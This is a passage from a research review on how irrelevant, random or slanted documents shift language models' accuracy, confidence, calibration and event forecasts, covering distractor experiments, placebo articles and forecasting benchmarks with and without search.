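The finding that random documents can improve answers has not held up well. Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, reproduced it with the original models and prompt, then looked at the wrong answers. The prompt asked for at most five tokens, the software cut every reply off after fifteen, and the model had to write NO-RES if it found no answer. Many replies were wrong because they were cut short or because the model wrote NO-RES even though the answer was in the text it was given. These failures were often more common when the model had only the gold passage, so adding documents seemed to help.

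The clearest case was Llama-3-8B, which scored 14.6% with the gold passage alone and 68.7% with twelve random documents added. Without the random documents, 73.6% of its replies contained placeholder text, such as a blank line to fill in. Adding them made the model more likely to reply in a usable form.

The team then used each model's proper chat format, raised the token limit from five to 100, and removed the NO-RES option. Llama-3-8B now scored 87.0% with the gold passage alone and 85.1% with fourteen random documents added. Four other models lost between 0.2 and 2.6 points. With a reworded prompt, Qwen2.5-7B still gained about 2 points from random documents, but the other four models didn't.

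So a few random documents do little harm when the answer is in the input. NoisyBench added 100 random documents, and the seven models it tested lost between 8% and 64% of their harmonic mean scores. In one case, random documents did more harm than hard distractors. DeepSeek-R1-0528's score on MultihopRAG fell from 70.0 to 41.0 with random documents and to 63.3 with hard distractors. The length of the input may explain some of these losses.

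Yoran and colleagues found that a single random passage did serious harm when it replaced the useful passage instead of being added to it. Their model had to ignore the random passage and answer from memory. A forecaster is often in a similar position, because no article from before the event contains the answer. The experiments with a gold passage may therefore understate the risk to forecasts, and they give no good reason to pad a forecaster's input with random text.

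### What accuracy leaves out

A distractor can change a model's probabilities without changing its answer. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) measured logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities for its next token. Irrelevant or random text slightly lowered the logit of the correct answer in all but one of the models tested. If a model's probability for the correct answer falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the model will usually still give that answer, and a test of accuracy will show no effect.

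The same thing can happen with a forecast. If a feature article about a logo raises the probability of bankruptcy from 0.30 to 0.39, the yes-or-no answer is still No and its accuracy doesn't change, but the expected Brier score of a calibrated forecaster worsens by about 0.008. On another question, a distractor might lower the probability from 0.51 to 0.49, which flips the answer but worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0004. A loss of 7 points in accuracy therefore can't be converted into an average shift in probability.

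Accuracy also doesn't measure the direction of a shift, since it only records whether an answer, such as the name of a film, is right or wrong. A forecast can be too high or too low, and the remedy may depend on which.

The two fields also mean different things by "irrelevant". In question answering, a passage usually counts as irrelevant if it lacks the answer, but it can still contain a useful hint. *Llama See, Llama Do* gives the example of a prompt that begins "In Argentina, people speak the language of". Llama-3.1-8B's top continuations included "love" and "football". Adding a sentence saying that the main language in Russia is Russian shifted them to words such as "Spanish". That sentence contains no information about Argentina, but it made clear what kind of answer the prompt called for. Similarly, an article with a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 could still help a forecaster by clarifying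 the question.

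## Experiments on stated confidence under irrelevant passages

A few researchers have measured how irrelevant text affects a model's confidence as well as its accuracy. Their results seem to conflict, because irrelevant passages made models less confident in one experiment and more confident in another.

### Irrelevant text where there was none

Kim and colleagues tested the effect of irrelevant passages by replacing each question's supporting passage with one from another question, so a question about bacteria might come with a passage about waves. The questions came from SciQ (science exams), TriviaQA (general knowledge) and GSM8K (school maths). The model gave its best guess and a probability that the guess was correct, and the team compared both with what it gave without a passage.

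| Model and questions | Confidence, no passage | Confidence, irrelevant passage | Accuracy, no passage | Accuracy, irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, SciQ | 0.851 | 0.714 | 0.670 | 0.530 |
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 0.827 | 0.690 | 0.846 | 0.698 |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 0.740 | 0.765 | 0.078 | 0.066 |
| GPT-4o, SciQ | 0.925 | 0.861 | 0.730 | 0.700 |
| GPT-4o, TriviaQA | 0.915 | 0.878 | 0.940 | 0.935 |
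| GPT-4o, GSM8K | 0.924 | 0.890 | 0.240 | 0.195 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, SciQ | 0.930 | 0.554 | 0.650 | 0.660 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, TriviaQA | 0.909 | 0.450 | 0.855 | 0.620 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, GSM8K | 0.987 | 0.546 | 0.165 | 0.150 |

Confidence fell in eight of the nine rows. GPT-4o's confidence changed much less than GPT-3.5's. All three models date from 2024 or earlier. On SciQ, irrelevant passages lowered GPT-3.5's confidence more than false ones did. Its confidence was 0.714 with irrelevant passages and 0.827 with passages rewritten to contradict the facts.

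A model should become less confident when it gets more answers wrong. On SciQ, GPT-3.5's confidence and accuracy fell by almost the same amount, so it remained overconfident by about 0.18 on average. But its ECE rose from 0.18 to 0.26. ECE can exceed the average gap between confidence and accuracy only if the model is overconfident on some groups of answers and underconfident on others. GPT-3.5 therefore lowered its confidence partly on answers for which higher confidence was justified.

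Oddly, Gemini's stated confidence on SciQ dropped from 0.93 to 0.55, even though its answers were as accurate as before. The prompt's wording may explain the drop, since Gemini was told to give the probability that its guess was correct "based on the given evidence". A model could reasonably give a low probability if the evidence was a passage about waves that didn't support the answer, even if it could answer correctly without the passage.

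The team also recorded the probability that each model assigned to the words of its answer, without asking it to state a number. By this measure, Gemini's confidence fell only from 0.90 to 0.86 on SciQ and stayed at 0.88 on TriviaQA, even though its TriviaQA accuracy fell from 84% to 59%. The passage therefore changed Gemini's stated confidence far more than it changed the probabilities Gemini assigned to its answers.

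The third measure, how often a model repeated its most common answer over several attempts, did not fall consistently, and GPT-4o's figure for TriviaQA rose from 0.845 to 0.943. Across the two GPT models, the p-values for a change were 0.059 for stated confidence, 0.012 for answer probability and 0.37 for repeated answers. Each test compared only six pairs of averages, so none is strong evidence.

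Kim and colleagues then tried passages from a different field, such as a worked maths solution beside a science question. Confidence, accuracy and ECE stayed closer to their no-passage levels with these passages than with passages from the question's own field. The team suggests that a model may fail to recognise a passage as irrelevant when it comes from the same field as the question. Most of the irrelevant articles that a news search returns share the question's field.

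### Irrelevant text beside the right passage

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, began with models that already had the answer in front of them. They sorted passages into four types:

- **Gold:** the passage supports the correct answer.
- **Counterfactual:** the passage supports a wrong answer, which makes it false evidence.
- **Relevant:** the passage is on the question's topic but doesn't contain enough to answer it. It might mention the right person but the wrong facts, describe the right kind of relationship between other people, or give general background.
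- **Irrelevant:** the passage is on a different subject.

The passages they call "relevant" are therefore on topic but irrelevant, and the ones they call "irrelevant" are unrelated. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote all the passages except the gold ones.

Each model answered questions from four datasets, first with the gold passage alone and then with two more passages, both of the same type. It reasoned step by step and stated its confidence as a percentage. AUROC here compares the model's confidence in its right answers with its confidence in its wrong ones. The table averages the results over the three possible positions of the gold passage.

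| Passages | Llama-3.1-8B: ECE | Llama-3.1-8B: AUROC | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B: ECE | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold only | 0.093 | 0.684 | 0.108 | 0.653 |
| Gold and two topical | 0.142 | 0.580 | 0.131 | 0.598 |
| Gold and two unrelated | 0.163 | 0.549 | 0.121 | 0.606 |
| Gold and two counterfactual | 0.492 | 0.504 | 0.491 | 0.494 |

Average confidence rose when the team added topical or unrelated passages, although neither kind gave any more reason to trust the answer. With the counterfactual passages, confidence barely changed, while ECE rose to almost 0.5. Confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right, as measured by AUROC. With two unrelated passages, Llama's AUROC was only slightly better than chance.

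It isn't clear whether topical or unrelated passages do more harm here. In the team's main comparison, which used two of the datasets, unrelated passages lowered AUROC by 8.6% for Llama and 15.7% for the DeepSeek model, compared with 4.6% and 10.7% for topical ones. Kim and colleagues found the reverse for passages from another field. In the table, the DeepSeek model's results differ slightly in the other direction. The team puts the margin of error at about 0.035 for its 800-question datasets and 0.08 for the smallest, which has 150 questions, so differences this small may be noise.

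Liu and colleagues suggest that the models became more certain simply because they had more text. This would be a problem for a forecaster that reads fifteen summaries, but the explanation is only a guess. Their models are also small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and were poorly calibrated even without planted distractors. When four such models answered from the top three passages of an ordinary Wikipedia search, their average ECE ranged from 0.41 to 0.58.

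### Which way does confidence move?

Kim and colleagues compared giving a model no passage with giving it an irrelevant one, while Liu and colleagues compared the right passage alone with the right passage plus two useless ones. When a model has only a passage about waves, the lack of support for its guess about bacteria is evident, so it lowers its stated confidence. When it also has the right passage, its answer is still supported, and the extra text may make the evidence look more substantial. If this explanation is right, irrelevant text lowers confidence when it is the only text provided and raises it when added to good evidence.

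NoisyBench gives some support to the first half of that explanation. Lee and colleagues found that as they added distractors, a model's confidence fell and the entropy of its output rose, meaning that it spread its probability more widely over the possible outputs. Many NoisyBench problems, such as those in maths, have no supporting passage, so adding distractors to them is closer to Kim and colleagues' design.

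A medical study allows a better test, because it used both designs on the same questions. Ozaki, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, gave nine models 2,206 multiple-choice questions from the MedMCQA dataset. The models saw no document, three irrelevant documents, an explanation of the correct answer, or that explanation with two irrelevant documents. The irrelevant documents were explanations of other questions. The team measured a model's confidence as the highest probability it gave to any of the four options, rather than asking the model to state its confidence.

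The study reports confidence separately for right and wrong answers, so the table below gives overall averages calculated by weighting the two by accuracy. These averages are for documents placed before the question. The table leaves out four models whose accuracy fell or barely improved when they received the correct explanation. One of them, Llama-3.1-70B, dropped from 59% to 21%, probably because it couldn't process the format correctly.

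| Model | No document | Three irrelevant | Correct explanation | Correct explanation and two irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 (3.8B) | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Meditron-70B | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

Neither half of the explanation fits the results well. Irrelevant documents alone should have lowered confidence, but Phi-3.5's rose from 0.57 to 0.85 while its accuracy stayed at 52%. Qwen2.5-72B became slightly more confident while its accuracy fell from 60% to 46%. Adding irrelevant documents to the correct explanation should have raised confidence, but no model's confidence changed by more than about 0.03, and the direction varied. Ozaki and colleagues conclude that irrelevant documents rarely raise confidence, which is fair for most of their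 models, but Phi-3.5 is a large exception.

Some of the disagreement could come from how researchers measure confidence. The medical study used option probabilities, and Gemini's results show that a model's stated confidence can fall sharply while the probability of its answer hardly changes. The medical models also answered without reasoning first, whereas Liu and colleagues' models reasoned step by step. Differences in the starting documents may still matter, but they don't predict whether a given model's confidence will rise or fall.

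Calibration usually got worse, whether confidence rose or fell. Ozaki and colleagues used a variant of ECE that puts equal numbers of answers in each group. With three irrelevant documents, it rose from 0.06 to 0.34 for Phi-3.5 and from 0.04 to 0.20 for Qwen2.5-72B, but stayed at 0.12 for Qwen2.5-14B. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o's ECE on SciQ improved slightly.

### How evidence reshapes a model's answers

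Two studies from 2026 examine how language models combine new evidence with their prior beliefs. Neither isolates irrelevant evidence, but both bear on why it might have an effect.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied messages that propose an answer. In one example, the model has to work out 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, and a calculator reports 137. They measured how probable the model found each answer before the message, and fitted a rule for what happened afterwards:

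p(y) ∝ q(y)^w × exp(φ(y))

Here q(y) is the probability of answer y before the message and p(y) is its probability afterwards. The term φ boosts the proposed answer and is zero for every other answer. The exponent w is the weight given to the model's earlier probabilities. Bayes' rule requires w = 1, but Kawada and Kellis measured values between 0.20 and 0.65 on arithmetic problems. Suppose a model's odds for 127 over 137 are 9 to 1 before it receives the calculator's answer. With w = 0.4, those odds shrink to about 2.4 to 1 before the boost for 137 is applied.

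Every message in this design proposes an answer, so the measured weights may not apply to a document that proposes none. If they did, the rule would predict dilution. An irrelevant article would have φ = 0 for every answer, and with w = 0.4 it would lower a forecast of 0.90 to 0.71 and raise one of 0.02 to 0.17. The rule applies again with each message, so a second such article would raise the 0.17 to 0.35. Dilution fits the falling confidence that Kim and colleagues observed and the growing entropy in NoisyBench, but not the rising confidence in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, where flattening the probabilities would also lower confidence.

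Kawada and Kellis also found that, on logic problems, models that had correctly rejected a proposed answer when asked to check it later adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when asked to solve the problem. If the same happens with irrelevant articles, a model could correctly label one as useless and still change its forecast because of it.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, give more reason for optimism. They invented a world in which a model must infer a protein's class from a series of experiments. They fixed the starting probabilities and the odds of each result for each class, so they could compute the correct probability of each class by Bayes' rule. Without reasoning, models generally broke the rule. Modern reasoning models computed the correct probabilities exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten results. When they could also run code, they closely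 approximated probabilities that can't be calculated with a formula.

A model that computes updates exactly would ignore irrelevant evidence if it were given the likelihood ratios, but news articles don't come with them. A forecaster has to estimate the ratio for each article, and doing the arithmetic correctly doesn't help if that estimate is wrong.

### From confidence in an answer to the probability of an event

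In most of these experiments, confidence is the model's probability that its own answer is right, and that answer can change. If GPT-3.5 gives one answer with 0.85 confidence, then reads a passage and gives a different answer with 0.71, the two numbers are probabilities of different claims. These experiments therefore test the irrelevance condition only loosely.

A forecast stays attached to one event, and it has a direction that confidence lacks. On a yes-or-no question, confidence in the likelier answer is whichever is larger, the forecast or one minus the forecast. The same change in confidence can therefore mean very different things:

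| Forecast before | Forecast after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

In the last row, the forecast changes from "probably not" to "probably", but confidence stays the same. The first row shows what a loss of confidence would mean for most forecasting questions. These questions tend to resolve No, so forecasts on them are usually low, and irrelevant articles that made a model less confident would mostly make its forecasts too high. Articles that made it more confident would push those forecasts towards zero.

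Low confidence also means different things for science questions and forecasts. A science question already has an answer, so a well-informed model can be nearly certain of it. Some future events are close to a coin toss no matter what the forecaster reads, so the best possible forecast for them is about 0.5.

Checking whether forecasts are consistent with each other wouldn't reveal the effect of an irrelevant article either. Filbry and colleagues ran such checks on real forecasting questions, including whether a *Spider-Man* film would score at least 95% on Rotten Tomatoes. A coherent model can't consider a score of at least 95% more likely than a score of at least 90%. But if an irrelevant article raises the probability of a bankruptcy from 0.30 to 0.39 and lowers the probability of survival from 0.70 to 0.61, the two still add up to 1. To detect the shift, researchers have to ask for the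 probability of the same event with and without the article.

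## Experiments that add articles to a forecaster's evidence

The most direct way to measure an article's effect on a forecast is to ask a system the same question with and without the article. The two forecasts can differ because of the article's content, the presence of an extra document, or chance, since a language model's forecast usually varies a little from run to run. Lu and Zhang measured all three effects, so their experiment is the closest to a direct test, but they did not use articles with a likelihood ratio known to be 1.

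### Small models with and without retrieval

Lu and Zhang took 500 resolved questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark that gathers questions from forecasting platforms. About two thirds came from the prediction market Polymarket. They dated each article by the day a web crawler collected it, because the publication dates in the archive ran from 1995 to 2029. The systems could retrieve only articles from the 60 days before the forecast date.

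The team built three forecasters on the Halawi design, each of which reports the median of five forecasts:

- **Qwen-vanilla** uses Qwen2.5-7B and keeps up to ten articles with a relevance rating of 4 or more.
- **Qwen-calibrated** uses the same model but keeps at most five articles, rated 5 or more. Its prompt adds that most such questions resolve No, and that coverage of a possibility isn't evidence that it will happen.
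- **Hermes** uses Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B with the same settings as Qwen-vanilla.

| Forecaster | Average forecast | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-vanilla, no retrieval | 0.33 | 0.707 | 0.159 | 0.183 |
| Qwen-vanilla, with retrieval | 0.49 | 0.722 | 0.250 | 0.343 |
| Qwen-calibrated, with retrieval | 0.39 | 0.744 | 0.184 | 0.242 |
| Hermes, no retrieval | 0.42 | 0.719 | 0.192 | 0.270 |
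| Hermes, with retrieval | 0.48 | 0.750 | 0.226 | 0.325 |

Retrieval worsened Qwen-vanilla's Brier score from 0.159 to 0.250, the score a forecaster would get by answering 0.5 every time. Yet its AUROC rose slightly, so the articles helped it a little in telling likely events from unlikely ones. The Brier score worsened because its forecasts rose for likely and unlikely events alike, averaging 0.49 with retrieval, although only 15% of the questions resolved Yes.

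This general rise seems to account for nearly all of the worsening in the Brier score. Without retrieval, Qwen-vanilla's forecasts were already 0.18 too high on average, and retrieval added another 0.16. By the formula for a shifted forecast, the same rise on every question would have worsened the score by 0.16² + 2 × 0.16 × 0.18, or 0.083. The score actually worsened by 0.091. For Hermes, the same calculation gives 0.036, and the actual figure was 0.034. Lu and Zhang don't make this calculation, and it is only an approximation, since the rise must have varied between questions.

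Lu and Zhang found that the average forecast rose from 0.20 with no retrieved documents to 0.46 with three to five. The forecasts were far too high overall, so the models were reading too much into the coverage, though some of the rise could be reasonable if events that are about to happen get more coverage. Lu and Zhang give examples of real news that misled the models, including a report that Zelensky had sent Trump an apology letter, and suggest that the models treat any text on the right topic as strong evidence. The comparison can't show which articles caused the rise, because the searches returned useful and useless articles together.

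### Adding five balanced articles

Lu and Zhang measured the noise floor by running each system twice with different random seeds and no added articles. For Qwen-vanilla, the two forecasts for a question differed by 0.06 on average, and 12% of forecasts crossed 0.5 between runs.

They then added a neutral placebo of five articles per question. A language model wrote the articles, with instructions to cover the topic and give equal weight to developments pointing towards Yes and towards No. The last column of the table below applies the cost formula to the average shift. Like the earlier estimates, it is an approximation and not a result from the paper.

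| Forecaster | Average shift | Brier score before | Brier score after | Actual loss | Loss estimated from the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-vanilla | +0.036 | 0.250 | 0.272 | 0.022 | 0.026 |
| Qwen-calibrated | +0.070 | 0.184 | 0.227 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| Hermes | +0.029 | 0.226 | 0.252 | 0.026 | 0.020 |

All three systems raised their forecasts and became less accurate. Qwen-calibrated's forecasts averaged 0.39 before the placebo, 0.24 above the share of questions that resolved Yes. Raising them by 0.07 should therefore increase mean squared error by 0.07² + 2 × 0.07 × 0.24, or about 0.039. Of that, 0.005 comes from the size of the shift and 0.034 from the articles raising forecasts that were already too high. The same rise would increase a well-calibrated forecaster's error much less.

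The upward placebo shifts of 0.036 and 0.029 are probably real, even though they are smaller than the noise floor of 0.06. The noise floor is the average size of a change in either direction, whereas rises and falls cancel out in the placebo shifts. Over 500 questions, random variation on the scale of the noise floor would mostly cancel out, leaving an average shift well below 0.01. However, Lu and Zhang give no confidence intervals for the placebo shifts.

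Individual forecasts moved in both directions. With the placebo, 23% of Qwen-calibrated's forecasts below 0.5 rose above it, and 24% of those above 0.5 fell below it. For Qwen-vanilla, the figures were 30% and 17%. The average shift can therefore be only a few hundredths even when forecasts on single questions change much more.

A drift towards 0.5, like the one Albertazzi and colleagues saw in people, could explain the rise for Qwen-calibrated. It fits the other two systems less well, because their average forecasts were already 0.49 and 0.48 and the placebo raised them past 0.5, to about 0.53 and 0.51. These two systems probably also treated the coverage itself as evidence that the event would happen.

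It's hard to say how much of this was a mistake, because a balanced article can still be relevant. One question was whether China would unban Bitcoin by 30 June, which had a market probability of 1%. News that gave equal weight to signs for and against an unbanning would be surprising if nothing were happening, so a reader who trusted it should raise the forecast. Some of the articles weren't balanced. The printed example, for a question about whether the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent, describes subpoenas from two regulators and a shortfall of nearly $1 billion in reserves. Anyone who believed that would be right to think insolvency more likely.

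The added articles may also have displaced useful ones. Qwen-calibrated, which had the largest shift, reads at most five documents, so five new articles could replace everything it would otherwise have read. All three systems also use models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are far weaker than those in the best forecasters of 2026.

### A genuine article and newer models

Lu and Zhang designed the placebo as a control for a study of deliberate fabrication, in which invented articles that favoured one answer moved forecasts much further than the placebo did. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, ran a similar study on newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Their control was a real news article from the same period that the system hadn't retrieved, placed first among the five passages the model read. They tested it on 57 questions about stock returns and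 90 prediction-market questions.

On the market questions, the genuine article moved 17% of forecasts across 0.5 (95% confidence interval 12% to 24%). Some of this was noise, since 7% of market forecasts crossed 0.5 even when the team had added an article to the archive but the search hadn't returned it. Reading one more real article therefore seems to have moved about 10% of forecasts across 0.5 beyond the noise. In sports, the genuine article moved only 7% across, no more than the noise.

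The stock results are harder to interpret. Each decision could be up, down or "no call" (a predicted move too small to act on). Adding the genuine article changed 22% of decisions. Rerunning the system with nothing added changed 18% when it made one forecast per question, and 9% when it took the median of eight. The article's own effect could be anywhere from 4 to 14 percentage points, depending on which figure is the right comparison. The median change in the predicted return was only 0.2 percentage points, so many of the changed decisions probably started close to a cut-off.

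Zhang and Stadie conclude that the presence of a new document accounts for about a third of a fabricated article's effect. That estimate is probably too high because it includes noise. It also doesn't isolate the effect of irrelevant text, because the control articles were fresh news and some may have contained useful information, which a forecaster should respond to. Still, the control articles have an advantage over Lu and Zhang's placebo because they weren't written for the experiment.

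### Adding ordinary search results

In practice, a search gives a forecaster a mixture of articles that can help on one question and hurt on another. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2025) gave four models 150 questions, 25 in each of six categories, first without news and then with up to ten search snippets from before the question opened.

| Model | Correct without news | Correct with news |
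|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94 | 99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 88 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99 | 94 |

These totals, calculated from the accuracy in each category, differ by only three to six questions, which could easily be due to chance. The differences within categories are larger. Averaged over the four models, accuracy rose from 47% to 59% on finance questions but fell from 63% to 49% on entertainment questions.

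The Brier scores in this experiment are less reliable than the accuracy figures. The models gave a yes-or-no answer and a confidence, and confidence in the answer seems to have been confused with the probability of Yes in the scoring. GPT-4.1 got 88% of geopolitics questions right without news, but its Brier score was 0.40. If its probabilities had matched its answers, its score would have been no worse than 0.34, even if it had been completely certain of every wrong answer.

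Karkar and Chopra also describe a case in which unrelated documents changed a forecast. The question was whether applications for MATS, a training programme, would open in March. Without news, the model recognised the programme, recalled that applications usually opened in March, and correctly answered Yes. With search snippets about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, the model took the question to be about the show, where registration opens months earlier, and answered No.

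The model reasoned sensibly about the trucking show, but the snippets had led it to answer a different question. This differs from the error in the logo example, where a forecaster misjudges the likelihood ratio of a useless article. Similarity search can lead a model to the wrong question whenever a name or acronym has a more famous meaning, but one example doesn't show how often this happens.

In another of their examples, the model first answered No when asked whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June, then switched to Yes after reading speculative headlines that such a rise was likely. Amiraz and colleagues found that hedged statements were the most distracting of the passages they had a model write, and this case suggests that such statements can mislead forecasters too. But the headlines may have been real evidence at the time, and one wrong answer doesn't prove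 that the model was wrong to respond to them.

Tao, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *PROPHET*, estimated how useful retrieved articles were for 612 Polymarket questions, with about 560 articles per question. For each article, a language model estimated the probability of the correct answer if the event in the article had happened and if it had not. The difference is the article's support score, which is close to 1 if the article strongly supports the correct answer and 0 if it makes no difference. The scores clustered tightly around zero, averaging −0.013. By this estimate, most of the articles had almost no bearing on the answer, even though the team had already removed the obviously irrelevant ones.

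Tao and colleagues then gave five models either 10 or 20 articles, selected by similarity using one of seven embedding models. In 48 of the 70 combinations, the Brier score was worse than with no articles. GPT-4o-mini's score worsened in all 14 of its combinations, from 0.243 without articles to an average of about 0.285. Claude Sonnet 4's score changed much less, from 0.186 to an average of 0.189, and Doubao-1.5's improved in 12 of its 14 combinations. Using 20 articles instead of 10 made little difference.

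When the team instead chose the ten articles with the highest support scores, every model improved, which shows that the models could use good evidence when they got it. The support scores depend on the known outcome, so choosing the highest means choosing articles that point to the right answer. This removes misleading articles along with irrelevant ones, so removing only the irrelevant ones might not bring the same gain. A real forecaster couldn't select articles this way, because the outcome would still be unknown.

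### When the coverage leans one way

News coverage often leans one way, so irrelevant articles can do more damage on average than they would if their effects went in random directions. In *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini predict how prices would move on 111 Polymarket markets about the war in Ukraine. Sixty-five of the markets were about territory, such as whether Russia would capture a certain city by a certain date. The models first saw only a description of the market and its recent prices. In the fullest English-language version, they also saw a price chart, news articles, a war map and traders' comments.

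The extra material raised the territorial forecasts by 2.4 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.4 for GPT-5-mini and 0.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the last increase was not statistically significant. These shifts are smaller than most of those from Lu and Zhang's placebo. One likely reason is that the models always had the current market price, which gave them a good starting point. Adding only the news articles also increased all three models' errors. On the diplomatic markets, such as those about negotiations and sanctions, the full context did not make the forecasts less accurate.

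The team attributes the rise to how the coverage describes the war. In a sample of the three models' written reasoning, the phrase "if Russia succeeds" and close equivalents appeared 23 times, while the Ukrainian counterpart never did. An article about an assault on a city can make the city's fall easier to imagine, even if it contains little evidence about whether the city will fall by the deadline.

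When the added material raised a forecast, it moved it in the wrong direction 64% to 72% of the time. Khandoga and colleagues compare this with 50%, but that comparison probably overstates the effect. Only three of the 65 territorial markets resolved Yes, so most prices must have fallen towards zero, and upward shifts would tend to be wrong whatever caused them. The average shifts are better evidence that the text biased the forecasts. However, the experiment tests slanted coverage more than irrelevant coverage, and many of the articles were surely informative.

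### Updating as the news arrives

How models respond to relevant news also matters, because a forecaster that ignored all news would never be misled by an irrelevant article. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) compared models' updates with those of the human crowd on Metaculus. For each substantial comment on a question, they searched for news from the week before and kept the article closest in meaning to the comment. The resulting dataset, EvolveCast, contains 1,613 question-article pairs.

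Six models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters gave one forecast as of the day the question opened, and another as of the news article's date, with the article included. The team recorded whether each model's forecast went up, went down or stayed the same, and compared this with the change in the crowd's forecast. The models matched the crowd in 22% to 35% of cases, while picking one of the three options at random would match it 33% of the time. The models did better when the team asked only for the direction of the change, and the best one matched the crowd in 49% of cases.

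Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models respond too weakly to news. Even adding the crowd's current forecast to the prompt, which is very informative, brought no measurable improvement. But Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, points out that the team did not control which way the news pointed or directly compare the size of the models' updates with the crowd's. Another difficulty is that the models' two forecasts had different dates, and many forecasts should change as a deadline gets closer, even without any news.

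In Jhang's own experiment, people had already labelled each added sentence as making a statement about an everyday scene more or less likely. Across 15 set-ups, which included small models such as Qwen3.5-4B and much larger ones, the sentences moved the models' probabilities in the labelled direction by an average of 16 to 29 percentage points. Even small models can therefore respond strongly to new information when its bearing on the question is clear. The weak results on EvolveCast may be due more to the difficulty of judging what a headline implies for a forecast.

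EvolveCast's closest test of irrelevant evidence gave the models every news item since the question had opened, instead of only the latest. Two of the three models tested then agreed with the crowd less often about the direction of the forecast change. Agreement fell from 35% to 32% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 34% to 30% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Both more often changed their forecasts when the crowd's had stayed the same. When asked only for the direction, the 7-billion-parameter model wrongly answered "up" in 278 of the cases where the crowd hadn't moved, compared with 221 when it saw only the latest item.

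These mistakes resemble those that Lu and Zhang found increasing as the number of documents grew. But an unchanged crowd forecast doesn't prove that the news was irrelevant. Two important developments may have cancelled out, or the crowd may have already expected the news.

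## Benchmarks and error reports from forecasting with search

Many benchmarks run a forecaster on the same questions with and without search. These comparisons show whether search helps overall, and in most of the recent ones it does. They can't isolate the effect of irrelevant articles, but the individual errors that researchers describe alongside the scores reveal more about it.

### Scores with and without search

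*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested 17 language models on questions whose answers were not yet known, and gave some of the models retrieved news. According to Alur and colleagues, the best language-model forecaster in that round used no search, and adding search made forecasts less accurate.

A year later, Alur and colleagues found a clear benefit from search. On 76 ForecastBench questions from prediction markets, with market prices hidden, their forecaster's Brier score was 0.116 without search and 0.085 with agentic search. On the full set of 498 questions, the gain was smaller and depended on the type of search. The score was 0.1230 without search and barely better, at 0.1217, with a fixed search through the weaker of two commercial services. It was 0.1182 when the agent chose its own queries on that service and 0.1174 with a fixed search through the better service.

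The 2024 result may therefore reflect weak search. It may also reflect the choice of questions, since most of the 498 are about data series, such as stock prices or the monthly number of protests in Niger, and news may be less useful for forecasting those.

Alur and colleagues suspect that typical pages from the weaker service contained little relevant information, while the better service returned direct answers. They didn't test whether the irrelevant text made the forecasts worse. The forecaster might simply have had less relevant information.

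They also attribute the earlier result partly to market prices. ForecastBench's best forecaster could see the current price of each market question, and a price already reflects much of the news. In their own test, though, search helped almost as much when the forecaster could see prices. It improved the score by 0.028 (from 0.103 to 0.075) with prices and by 0.031 without them.

Four benchmarks from 2026 also found gains:

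- Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, saved what four search services returned for open questions, then had models forecast from the saved results.
- Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Hindcast*, gave nine open-weight models a frozen archive of Reddit posts.
- Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026), in *WORLDREASONER*, limited six models to a stored collection of dated articles.
- *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) compares forecasts of football matches with and without web access.

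| Benchmark | Forecaster | Measure | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alur and colleagues, 76 market questions | Their own system | Brier score | 0.116 | 0.085 |
| Alur and colleagues, 64 live markets | Their own system | Brier score | 0.361 | 0.100 |
| *ForecastGym* | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Brier score | 0.300 | 0.218 |
| *ForecastGym* | Claude Sonnet 5 | Brier score | 0.279 | 0.244 |
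| *Hindcast* | Qwen3-32B | Brier score | 0.234 | 0.179 |
| *WORLDREASONER* | Average of six models | Accuracy | 58.7% | 68.8% |
| *LLM-SoccerArena* | Average | Brier score | 0.535 | 0.512 |

The sizes of these gains aren't comparable. In the live test by Alur and colleagues, the forecaster without search did far worse than a constant answer of 0.5 would have, which left a lot of room for improvement. *Hindcast* included only markets for which the archive strongly supported the correct answer, so its gains are probably larger than they would be on ordinary questions. Even so, one of its nine models got worse with retrieval, and the paper reports that retrieval hurt where the archive contained only speculation.

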